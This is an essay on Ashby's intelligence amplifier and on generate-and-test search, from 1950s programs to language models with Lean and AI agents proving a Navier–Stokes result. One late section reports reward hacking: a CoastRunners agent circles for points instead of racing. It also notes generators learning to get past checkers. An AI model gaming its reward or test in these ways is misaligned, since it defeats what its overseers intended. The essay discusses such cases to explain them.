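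Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Ashby would have readily chosen the second, because he applied the same limit to people and machines. A programmer's aims also come from outside, from genes, parents, teachers and experiences that the programmer didn't choose. If a machine's aims don't count as its own for that reason, it is hard to see why a programmer's should. Samuel could reply that people have a will that isn't mechanical, but his program could beat him at checkers whether or not they do.

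## Could the search finish in time?

A machine that outdoes its designer is useful only if it finds the answer while it is still needed. Ashby's theorem sets no limit on how long the amplifier might take, and he expected critics to say that it would take too long to be useful. He devoted the whole second part of the amplifier paper, in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, to this objection.

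### How quickly the possibilities multiply

An answer to an economic problem is a list of settings, such as the ratio of coal to oil production and the difference between skilled and unskilled pay. If the list has n settings, each with k possible values, and the machine can test only complete lists, it may have to test kⁿ of them. Ashby took 1,000 settings with 100 values each, which gives 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible lists. Testing them all at one a second would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years. A machine that tested a trillion a second would still need more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years.

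Faster hardware therefore would not solve the problem. Minsky made the same point about chess in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Chess has some 10¹²⁰ lines of play, too many for even a computer that used every particle in the galaxy to work through.

Ashby's chess example overcounts the possible moves. He imagined a position with ten white and ten black men, each able to move to about six squares, and asked how many possibilities there are for the next two moves by each side. He counted 6¹⁰ choices at each move, which gives 6⁴⁰ possibilities for the four moves. Checking them at a million a second would take nearly a billion billion years. But 6¹⁰ is the number of ways to move all ten men at once. A chess player moves one man at a time, so there are about 60 choices at each move and 60⁴, or 13 million, lines of play, which would take 13 seconds to check at the same speed.

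The objection still holds after the correction, because each additional move multiplies the work by 60. Looking ten moves ahead instead of four would take the machine about 19,000 years. Ashby's multiplication also suits an economy better than it suits chess, since a government has to set all its policies at once.

He replied that these figures are upper bounds on the time a search could need, and gave four reasons why a real search might take much less.

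### Models, constraints and prior knowledge

One remedy is to search in a model. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months, while finding it by telescope might have taken a lifetime. This helps if translating the problem into the model, searching there and translating the answer back take less time in total than searching the real thing.

An economic amplifier would almost have to use a model, since each trial on a real economy lasts at least a year. But quicker trials only divide the total by a constant, which makes no practical difference to 10²⁰⁰⁰. Le Verrier and Adams, by contrast, avoided searching the sky point by point because they used the law of gravitation to calculate where a planet would have to be to disturb Uranus as it did.

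Constraints can also shorten the search. Four separate chair legs can move in 24 independent ways, but only six once they are joined in a chair. Similarly, each independent equation that the economic settings must satisfy lets the machine calculate one setting from the others. A hundred such equations would leave 10¹⁸⁰⁰ lists. Getting down to a trillion would take 994 equations, leaving only six settings free.

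Continuity is another kind of constraint. If a small change in a setting makes only a small change in the result, the machine can test a sample of values and move towards the better ones. Ashby's example is aircraft design, which is fairly direct except near critical speeds, where the behaviour of the air changes abruptly. Chess is full of abrupt changes, since moving a rook by one square can win or lose the game, and he thought this made it a misleading test for a mechanical brain. But in Ashby's drawing of the amplifier, channel G carries only *good* or *bad*. The machine can't make much use of continuity until G also carries a signal showing whether the results are getting closer to the goal, so the engineer has to find a way to measure closeness.

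Ashby illustrates the effect of prior knowledge with 144 states, of which 40 are solutions. If the solutions have no pattern, a searcher who tries states at random needs 144/40, or 3.6, trials on average. Suppose instead that the states are squares on a board, the solutions are the black squares, and the searcher knows from experience that they come in chequered blocks. Ashby's figures fit a board of 12 by 12 squares, with five chequered blocks of 16 squares and four that are all white. A searcher who starts in a chequered block finds a black square on the first or second try, which averages 1.5 tries. One who starts in a white block fails twice, recognises the block and moves to a chequered one, for an average of 3.5 tries in total. The overall average is 5/9 × 1.5 + 4/9 × 3.5, or about 2.4 tries.

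The saving is modest because more than a quarter of the states were solutions. Knowing where to look helps far more when solutions are rare, but it doesn't help when they have no pattern. The no-free-lunch theorem later generalized this second point. Ashby thought that after 200 years of science few problems were wholly new. But he wanted the amplifier for problems that science had failed to solve, and existing knowledge is least likely to be enough for those.

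### One part at a time

Ashby's most powerful way to shorten the search is to select each component separately. If the machine can check whether one setting is right regardless of the others, it needs at most 100 tests for each of the 1,000 settings, or 100,000 in all. At one test a second, that takes a little over a day.

For example, a bicycle lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief has to try at most 40 positions, but this shortcut works only because each dial gives a separate signal.

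Many real problems lie between these extremes. Suppose Ashby's 1,000 settings fall into groups, and the machine can judge each group on its own but has to get every setting in the group right at the same time:

| Settings in each group | Tests needed at most | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | a tenth of a second |
| 2 | 5 million | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 2 trillion | 23 days |
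| 10 | 10²² | about 300 million years |
| 1,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁶ years |

The remedy therefore depends on how far a system divides into parts that don't affect one another. Ashby calls such a system *reducible*, and in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he argues that most of the world is like this. If everything affected everything else, turning a page of his book might change the lights, move the table and alter the speed of the clock. In the amplifier paper, he adds that many social and economic variables probably stay constant for long periods. A variable passes on no changes while it is constant, so a large problem temporarily breaks up into smaller ones. He admits that nobody had yet explored the question adequately.

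This is hard to reconcile with his reasons for wanting an amplifier. If an economy is too interconnected for scientists to vary one factor at a time, as he had argued, a machine can't select the settings one at a time either. If the settings are independent, experts could find them one by one and would need the machine less. An amplifier would be most useful between these extremes, when the settings form small groups that are independent of each other. A group of five settings has ten billion combinations, far too many for people to test by hand, but in the table the machine gets through 200 such groups in just over three weeks.

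The table also assumes quick tests. Ashby's "little over a day" is the time needed for 100,000 tests at one second each. If each test were run on a real economy and took a year, the same number would take 100,000 years.

### One atom in four minutes

In the textbook, Ashby gives the example of finding one particular atom in the visible universe, which by his count contains about 10⁷³ atoms. Testing them at a million a second would take about 3 × 10⁵⁹ years. But if the searcher can ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then divide that half in two and ask again, each answer halves the number of candidates. Since 2²⁴³ is slightly more than 10⁷³, 243 questions are enough, and at one a second they take just over four minutes.

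Repeated halving finds one candidate among N with about log₂N questions. Ashby calls this the lower bound on the time a search takes, and points out that writing the answer in binary takes the same time, with one digit for each question. For his economic problem, the lower bound is 6,644 questions, which would take less than two hours at one question a second.

Ashby's argument depends on his condition "assuming it possible". Halving requires a question that splits the candidates and a way to answer it without first finding the atom. A person looking up a word can halve a dictionary because the words are in alphabetical order. The positions on the shower dial in the earlier example are in no order, so a reading of "too cold" rules out only one of them. If they were in order of temperature, the same reading would also rule out every lower position, and halving would be possible.

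For the economy, the first question would be which half of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ lists of policies contains the right one. Nobody knows of a test that would answer this, since running the economy on one list shows only how that list performs.

### What each trial is worth

Blind search and halving end with the same answer, so both have to make the same selection. They differ in how much each trial contributes to it.

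Ashby set his readers an exercise on this, which was to find a particular card in a pack. Turning the cards over one at a time means looking at 26 or 27 on average, while returning each wrong card and reshuffling raises the average to 52. Six yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the card is red, are always enough to identify it.

The general case needs only a little algebra. Suppose one candidate in N is right, and a machine tries candidates at random without keeping a record. An acceptance cuts N possibilities to one, which is worth log₂N bits. A rejection cuts N possibilities to N − 1, which is worth only log₂(N/(N − 1)), or about 1.44/N bits when N is large. Since each trial has a 1 in N chance of acceptance, its average worth in bits is

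(1/N) log₂N + (1 − 1/N) log₂(N/(N − 1)) ≈ (log₂N + 1.44)/N

The machine makes N trials on average, so it receives about log₂N + 1.44 bits in all. With N = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, the two methods compare like this:

| | Blind search | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of trials | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Bits per trial | 0.00002 | 1 |
| Bits in all | 21.4 | 20 |
| Time at one trial a second | 12 days | 20 seconds |

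In the blind search, a million rejections together supply about 1.4 bits, and the single acceptance supplies 20. The total is slightly more than the 20 bits needed to identify the answer because a machine that keeps no record of its trials sometimes rejects the same candidate twice. A machine that never repeats a candidate receives exactly 20 bits, but it still makes half a million trials on average.

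This is why Ashby's two bounds are so far apart. At the upper bound, the machine learns almost nothing from a wrong answer, while at the lower bound every reply gives it a full bit, the most that a yes or no can carry. Ashby correctly concluded that mentioning the upper bound was not enough to discredit his method, but mentioning the lower bound does just as little to support it, because the number of bits in an answer doesn't show how many bits each trial will provide.

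### Machines that tried everything

McCarthy co-edited *Automata Studies*, the 1956 volume that contained Ashby's paper, and his own paper in it, *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, is about the same kind of search. He calls a problem well defined if a test can confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. Solving the problem then means inverting the test. Given a function f and a result r, the machine has to find an input n for which f(n) = r.

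A machine can do this by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Some inputs may make the calculation run for ever, so the machine has to divide its time among many inputs instead of finishing each before starting the next. It will then find a solution if there is one, but if there is none, it will search for ever. McCarthy called the method "extremely inefficient" and compared it to looking for a proof by checking every possible English essay. He considered cleverer orders in which to try candidates, such as starting with simple functions of the numbers in the question, but none of them gave the machine a way to detect that it was close to a solution.

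McCarthy also noticed that knowing a property of the solution helps mainly when the machine can use it to generate candidates, not just to test them. In Turing's puzzle about the sum of a number's digits, the answer has to be a square. If the machine generates only squares, it has seven candidates, from 64 to 196, and the second is the answer. Otherwise it has to go through 149 candidates one by one, checking whether each is a square.

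McCarthy wrote his paper in 1952. In *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), he recalled that "even at the time the idea didn't seem promising". The method used no facts except the test itself. He had spent most of his time thinking about machines that would use knowledge, but he couldn't yet make those ideas definite enough.

Richard Friedberg tried blind search on a real computer, an IBM 704. He told The Harvard Crimson that for machines to translate languages or practise a profession, people would have to either reduce these activities to an exact science or build machines that could manage without precise instructions. He chose the second approach. He used the IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler computer called Herman, with a "teacher" that checked Herman's results and a "learner" that altered its program.

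Herman's programs had 64 instructions, initially chosen at random. A typical task was to read two stored bits and write a 1 only if both were 1. The learner tried many programs and, at each position, came to favour the instruction that had most often accompanied success. Friedberg reported limited success in 1958. Herman learned some very simple tasks, but according to Minsky it took about 1,000 times as long as picking whole programs at random would have.

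A year later, *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959) described a series of improvements. The researchers compared machines with and without the scoring of individual instructions and concluded that scoring could help. Minsky disagreed, because even the improved machine was slightly slower than chance, and he thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random. An instruction is rarely good or bad by itself, so scoring each one separately credits the wrong thing. He was more impressed by another of their experiments, which divided a problem into parts and solved them in order. It succeeded without any scoring, as Ashby's argument about components would suggest.

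### Hills and mesas

Minsky thought Ashby's discussion of search was excellent, but he was not convinced that ultrastability was a useful idea. It seemed to him little more than a machine's ability "to search until something stops it".

Hill climbing is a better method where it works, but it depends on Ashby's continuity. The machine changes each setting slightly, records which changes improve the result, and takes a step in the best direction. With 1,000 settings, each step needs about 1,000 small tests, so the number of tests per step grows in proportion to the number of settings instead of exponentially.

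The familiar difficulty is that the machine may stop at the top of a small hill when there is a higher one elsewhere. Minsky thought that really hard problems usually had a worse problem, which is that a small change tends to make either no difference or a very large one. The landscape then consists of mesas, and the machine wanders on level ground with nothing to show which way is up. Friedberg's programs behaved like this, since changing one instruction in a program that doesn't work usually produces another program that doesn't work.

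Minsky doubted that hill climbing alone would ever give an efficient, general problem-solver. It has gone further than he expected because researchers learned to choose measures of error that change smoothly as the system is adjusted. A modern neural network learns by adjusting billions of weights in small steps to reduce such an error.

Richer feedback helps for the same reason. Minsky quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell, who doubted that a chess machine could learn anything in the available time from "win, lose, or draw". A result with three possible outcomes carries at most 1.58 bits of information. If a program must set 100 weights, each to about one part in a thousand, it needs 10 bits per weight, or 1,000 bits in total. That would take more than 630 games even if every result carried the maximum information, and real results carry much less. Samuel's checkers program learned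 from every move, not just from the final result. It compared its immediate estimate of a position with the estimate it reached by looking several moves ahead, and treated the difference as an error to correct.

### Knowing where to look

Newell worked with Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon on the Logic Theory program, which was given guidance about where to search. The program, which Minsky describes in detail, proved theorems in elementary logic from five axioms and three rules of inference. It worked backwards from the theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which the theorem would follow in one step. If there was none, it looked for other statements that would be enough to prove the theorem, and tried to prove those in the same way. In some versions it took the simpler-looking statements first and dropped those that were probably false. A blind program would instead derive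 everything it could from the axioms until the theorem happened to appear.

Researchers call such methods *heuristics*. They usually save time but sometimes fail. Even a crude heuristic can save a lot of time. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and each step offers ten choices. A machine that tries a million sequences a second would need about three million years to try all 10²⁰. If a heuristic correctly rules out seven of the ten choices at each step, the machine can try the remaining 3²⁰ sequences in about an hour. But the number of sequences still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a proof of 40 steps would take nearly 400,000 years even with this heuristic.

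The Logic Theory program was not efficient. Minsky reports that its extra heuristics did little to improve its general performance, and that it did not surpass its designers. The logician Hao Wang criticised it because known systematic methods could prove the same theorems with far less computing, and would eventually prove any provable statement of that kind.

Wang's program used mathematical discoveries about logic to keep the search short, so it succeeded without trying every possible proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave their program rules of thumb for solving problems, while Wang based his on a better understanding of one subject. Minsky expected a program for real mathematics to need both.

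### How much the trials can supply

We can estimate how much of the selection has to come from knowledge. In Turing's puzzle, knowing that the answer is a square supplies 4.4 of the 7.2 bits, and testing the seven squares supplies the other 2.8.

The proportion becomes much more lopsided for large problems. A machine that makes a trillion tests a second for a year can test about 3 × 10¹⁹ candidates. Picking one from that many is a selection of 65 bits, but Ashby's problem with 1,000 settings requires 6,644 bits. If each test shows only whether one complete list is right, at least 99 per cent of the selection has to come from something that narrows the search. A machine a million times faster would add only 20 bits. A mind or machine that solves a problem like this must have avoided generating nearly all the wrong lists, so it can't have relied only on the winnowing of ideas that Ashby admired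 in genius.

People don't have to supply all those bits one at a time. A short sentence like "the answer is a square" can rule out many candidates at once, and "judge each setting separately" can reduce 10²⁰⁰⁰ tests to 100,000. A designer who knows something like this can use a very small selection to produce an enormous one, which is what Ashby meant by amplification. But what the designer tells the machine has to be true of the problem, and the machine needs signals that let it use the information. When nobody knows anything suitable, the machine has to discover the structure for itself, perhaps by learning from easier problems which candidates are worth generating. The amplifier of 1956 couldn't do that. It used a noisy valve to supply candidates and a signal to reject them, so its candidates would be no better after a million failures than at the start.

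## What have machines that generate and test shown?

Ashby's amplifier would have kept generating equally poor candidates however long it ran, but within a few years of his paper other people were running programs that learned to generate better ones. These programs first succeeded at board games, where the rules determine who has won and a machine can play as many games as computing time allows.

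### Checkers, backgammon and chess

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, judged a position by adding up features such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 of them at a time. It learned the weights by playing against a copy of itself, adjusting its own weights as it went while the copy's stayed fixed. If the changing version won, the copy took over its weights. If it kept losing, the program set its largest weight to zero to escape a local optimum, where small adjustments no longer improved its play.

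The program won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, in 1962. Four years later it lost all eight of its games against the two players then contesting the world championship. Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that such machines were clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because most of them used one strategy throughout the game, and manoeuvre matters more than attack when the board is nearly empty. Practice couldn't fix this as long as the design allowed only one set of weights.

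Later designers gave their programs less knowledge and had them learn more by playing. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a neural network called TD-Gammon on about 1.5 million games of backgammon against itself, and it came close to the best human players. In 2017, the company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess, a method of looking ahead, and a network with random weights. AlphaZero had no human games to copy and no list of features. After nine hours and 44 million games against itself, it played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

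AlphaZero has the part that Ashby's amplifier lacked. Its network proposes promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then looks ahead along those moves and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network to propose the moves the search selected, so later searches start from better candidates.

Playing against itself also keeps a program's feedback informative. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn almost nothing from the results. Two equal players each win about half the time, if we ignore draws, so each result carries nearly a full bit of information.

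These programs show that a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer, even if the designer supplies no judgement about chess, which settles the question in the title of Ashby's 1952 paper. But games suit this method unusually well, because the designers know the rules exactly, losing a game does no harm, and winning is the only goal.

### Language models and proof checkers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore produce a different answer each time, and anyone who can pay for the computing can generate a million candidate answers.

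Mathematicians can check some of these candidates with Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs. A small program at its core tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. A language model and Lean together fit Ashby's design closely:

| Part | Job | In a search for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| X | has the problem | the draft proof |
| G | signals whether X has the wanted condition | Lean's verdict on the draft |
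| S | goes on changing X until it does | the program that requests a new draft after each rejection |
| U | carries the changes to X | the text of the new draft |
| V | supplies things to try | the language model |

The big difference is in V. Ashby used a noisy valve, while a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including proofs. To estimate how much this matters, suppose a proof is 200 tokens long and the model chooses each token from 50,000. Each token is then a selection of 15.6 bits, and the whole proof is a selection of about 3,120 bits. Even if a trillion trillion different texts would do, which takes off 80 bits, about 3,040 bits of selection are still needed. If one draft in a thousand passes, the checker supplies about 10 of those bits and the model supplies the other 3,030.

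This differs greatly from Ashby's picture of the genius, who selects from ideas that anybody could generate. But it fits his 1961 principle that selecting better than chance requires information. The model got that information from what mathematicians had written.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. AI agents settled the question in September 2026 by proving that a fluid initially at rest can break down in this way under a smooth outside force.

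OpenAI describes the search in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Each agent ran on a language model and could execute programs, read a stored copy of the web and message others in its group. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents were launched. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person some 700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

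The staff also did a good deal of selecting. They gave some groups the versions of the problem that assert smoothness and others the versions that assert breakdown. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours by proving breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used another AI system to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on. The winning group had received this kind of guidance.

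The proof was already finished when a different model spent 17 hours translating it and getting Lean to accept it. So during the 88 hours, the agents probably relied largely on their own judgement to decide which ideas were worth pursuing. Ashby's diagram describes the final check better than it describes the search.

Some of the agents' most important ideas had already been published. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow in layers. Each layer is well behaved, but an infinite cascade of them produces a breakdown. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that the large, slow movements amplify small, rapid ones, which take over just in time for the next round. By 2023 the pair had used the method to prove breakdown in a version of the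 Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force, whereas the prize problem requires a smooth one.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had also extended this method to smooth forces, with a lot of help from language models. They announced their proof for the Euler equations about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had begun its effort after hearing rumours about their work. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

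Whether this was amplification depends on what counts as input, as it did with the crane. The gain was enormous compared with the prompts that OpenAI's staff wrote, but much smaller compared with everything the model had learned from mathematicians. It was still a gain, because nobody had found a Navier–Stokes breakdown with a smooth force before, including the people who invented the method.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists more results from November. Alpöge and Buckmaster made heavy use of AI to prove that the Euler and Navier-Stokes equations can both break down with no outside force. Matei Coiculescu worked with them on the Euler proof. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. That proof existed only as an enormous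 Lean file, and mathematicians were just starting to extract its strategy.

### What Lean certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies a formal statement. Somebody still has to check that this statement is the one people had in mind, which Quanta Magazine describes as the crucial part of verification that humans must do.

Lean also doesn't certify any English explanation that comes with a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It wrote a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only the verdict might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

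Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the English paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and uses a different sum. They argue that the English proof needs the same scrutiny from reviewers as any other proof, but they don't dispute the theorem or claim that the proof is wrong.

### Right answers that nobody picks

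Most questions have no automatic checker like Lean, so a model may produce the right answer among its attempts without anyone being able to tell which one it is. Researchers study this by measuring how often at least one attempt is right and, separately, how often a selector picks a right one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small, older model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems, taking the most common answer as the final one. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, had a model make eight attempts at each of 500 software repairs and used other calls to language models to criticise and compare the results. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) covers a social task, predicting a particular person's stance. The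 model listed several possible stances and gave each a probability.

| Task | One attempt right | At least one right | Right after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27% | 88% | 45% |
| Software repair | 67% | 79% | 76% |
| A person's stance | – | 73% | 25% |

In the mathematics study, more attempts stopped helping after about 64, because the most common answer wins the vote even when it is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and scattered answers otherwise, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but the wrong one will almost certainly win the vote. Adding more attempts makes that result more likely.

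In the stance study, when the list included the right stance, the model picked it only 35 per cent of the time. The lists averaged nearly four stances, so a random choice would have done almost as well.

The selector for software did much better, although it had no access to the tests that decided whether a repair worked. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that a selector can start from a weak signal. If a judge picks the better of two candidates 55 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 independent judgements will be right about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 about 99.9 per cent. They also prove that more candidates don't help a selector that has no information about which are good. In one experiment, giving the judge access to the rest of the software raised the share of successful repairs from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent with the same candidates.

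These results support Ashby's view that selecting is a separate job from generating, often a harder one, and that it depends on information. But generating can also be the bottleneck. In the main software experiment, 89 per cent of the remaining failures were tasks where none of the eight attempts was right, and doubling the attempts to 16 barely helped. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), on models that have to run in limited memory, reports a set of programming tasks where 57 per cent had no correct program after 500 attempts, so even a perfect checker could not have solved them.

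### Does training add abilities or only selection?

Developers also use checkers to improve the generator. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that pass. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model anything new or only makes it better at selecting from what it could already do.

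Much of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly selects among answers a model can already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 trained models with their original versions on physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more often on problems that the original could sometimes solve. Problems that the original got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points.

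Training can even reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), it raised success on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. To see how both can happen, suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5 per cent of attempts. After training, it solves one on 60 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 30 per cent. But before training it had a 96 per cent chance of solving each problem within 64 attempts, and now it is certain to fail on one of them.

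But training does more than exaggerate the model's existing preferences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose success on hard competition problems rose from 10 to 19 per cent with training. Making the untrained model favour its most likely texts more strongly gave no consistent gain. They then let the untrained model write, substituting the trained model's choice only where the two preferred different tokens, about 4 per cent of the time. This recovered 90 per cent of the improvement. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent.

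Training for longer or on harder problems may add more. In the study of the 29 problems, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent, which the study describes as a modest gain in reasoning. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that a small model learned both to choose among strategies and to carry them out better, and that harder training problems encouraged better execution.

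From Ashby's point of view, the disagreement is partly about words. A model that used to solve a problem once in 64 attempts and now solves it once in two has gained five bits of selection, and for Ashby, intelligence consists of selection. Saying that the model could already solve the problem is a weak claim if it allows enough attempts, because by that standard Ashby's cubic centimetre of air could already write the trigonometric equation.

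AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can do more than improve skills a model already has, because its network began with random weights and had none. Even a terrible player wins half its games against an equally terrible one, so training always has successes to build on. A model that never solves a theorem gets the same rejection every time, so its supply of problems must include some that it can solve occasionally. OpenAI's agents likewise solved the Euler problem before Navier–Stokes.

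### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener warned in 1960 that the test may not capture what people want, which everything so far has assumed. He argued that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It may bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

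He was more worried about war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

Ashby's theorem has the same gap. It guarantees that if the amplifier settles, the signal through G is "good", but not that the signal is a good test. A strong search makes the gap more dangerous, because it can find loopholes in the test that its designers never thought of. The ability to find unforeseen solutions, which made the homeostat impressive, works just as well for finding these loopholes.

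In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and drove in circles hitting the same three. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

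A slightly faulty test can fail badly on hard problems, even when the machine isn't exploiting a loophole. Suppose a test accepts every correct program and one in every thousand wrong ones. If half the candidates are correct, 99.9 per cent of those that pass will be correct. If only one candidate in a million is correct, about a thousand wrong programs will pass for every correct one. Ashby wanted his amplifier for the hardest problems, where correct answers are rarest and the test therefore has to be most accurate.

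*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires that a checker give accurate verdicts, take much less compute to run than generating a candidate, and remain accurate when a generator is trained to get past it. The paper argues that only formal fields such as proofs, programs and games have checkers like this, and that human raters and AI judges fail the third requirement under enough pressure. Programs belong on that list with a reservation, because running a program shows what it does only on the cases tested. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) makes the related point that picking the candidate an AI judge scores highest can eventually produce worse answers as the number of candidates grows.

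### Proofs and societies

Ashby's example, a well-run society, meets none of these requirements. His three conditions leave out most of what people care about. Each trial is slow and can harm people, whereas Lean can reject a wrong proof before it harms anyone. And a government that had to meet the unemployment target could do so by changing how officials count the unemployed.

Better measurement would solve only part of the problem, because people often don't know exactly what they want. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) draw on cybernetics to define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They note that goals may be vague or never put into words, and stress that people must be able to change them later. Ashby's amplifier doesn't allow such changes, since its engineers fix the wanted condition before it starts.

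Programs can check solutions to parts of social problems. A program can confirm that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, and a machine can search millions of timetables for one that also keeps Friday afternoons free. The people who work and study at the school should decide whether keeping Friday afternoons free is a good goal.

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had the great advantage of a clearly defined goal. The mathematician Charles Fefferman had written the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, which sets out four precise statements. Proving any one of them would solve the problem. Mathematicians had accepted that description for a quarter of a century before the search began. Nobody has written a comparable description of a well-run society, and people would disagree about it if somebody did.

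## Does an intelligence amplifier make its user more intelligent?

When an AI model proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians knew it was true before they understood why. Similarly, Ashby's crane driver can lift a locomotive but is no stronger afterwards. Ashby wrote only that a brain-worker with an amplifier could "bring to his problems" an IQ of a million, not that the worker's own mind would improve.

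Ashby wanted answers, so it didn't trouble him that an amplifier might not make its user more intelligent. Other researchers of the early 1960s cared more about the user. They wanted augmentation, in which computers help people think.

### Licklider's working hours

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them, and then saw the answer at once. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few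 seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

In this study, one person observed himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical. He found that he was mainly keeping records, so he recorded less detail than he had planned.

If Licklider's figure of 85 per cent is accurate, a computer that did all his preparation instantly would let him finish the same work 6.7 times as fast, far below Ashby's ratio of 10,000 for the workman. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the remaining 15 per cent of the time would be Licklider's own thinking. But he also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he had often chosen what to work on by whether the clerical labour was feasible. A computer could therefore let him attempt different problems, which a ratio of speeds doesn't measure.

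Licklider proposed dividing the work accordingly. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle unlikely events that nobody had programmed the machine for. The computer would find information, turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data and plot the graphs. It could also suggest diagnoses and recognise patterns, but Licklider gave it a "clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

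This nearly reverses Ashby's arrangement, because the user, not the machine, accepts or rejects the candidates. The computer might still do most of the selecting as measured in bits, since finding one paper among thousands is a much larger selection than accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. But Licklider reserved for people the selections he thought required judgement.

Licklider also wanted computers to help formulate problems, a stage that Ashby's puzzles leave out. In 1960, programmers had to work out a problem completely before a computer could start on it. Licklider thought many problems would become clear only through trial and error, with the machine exposing flaws in the reasoning.

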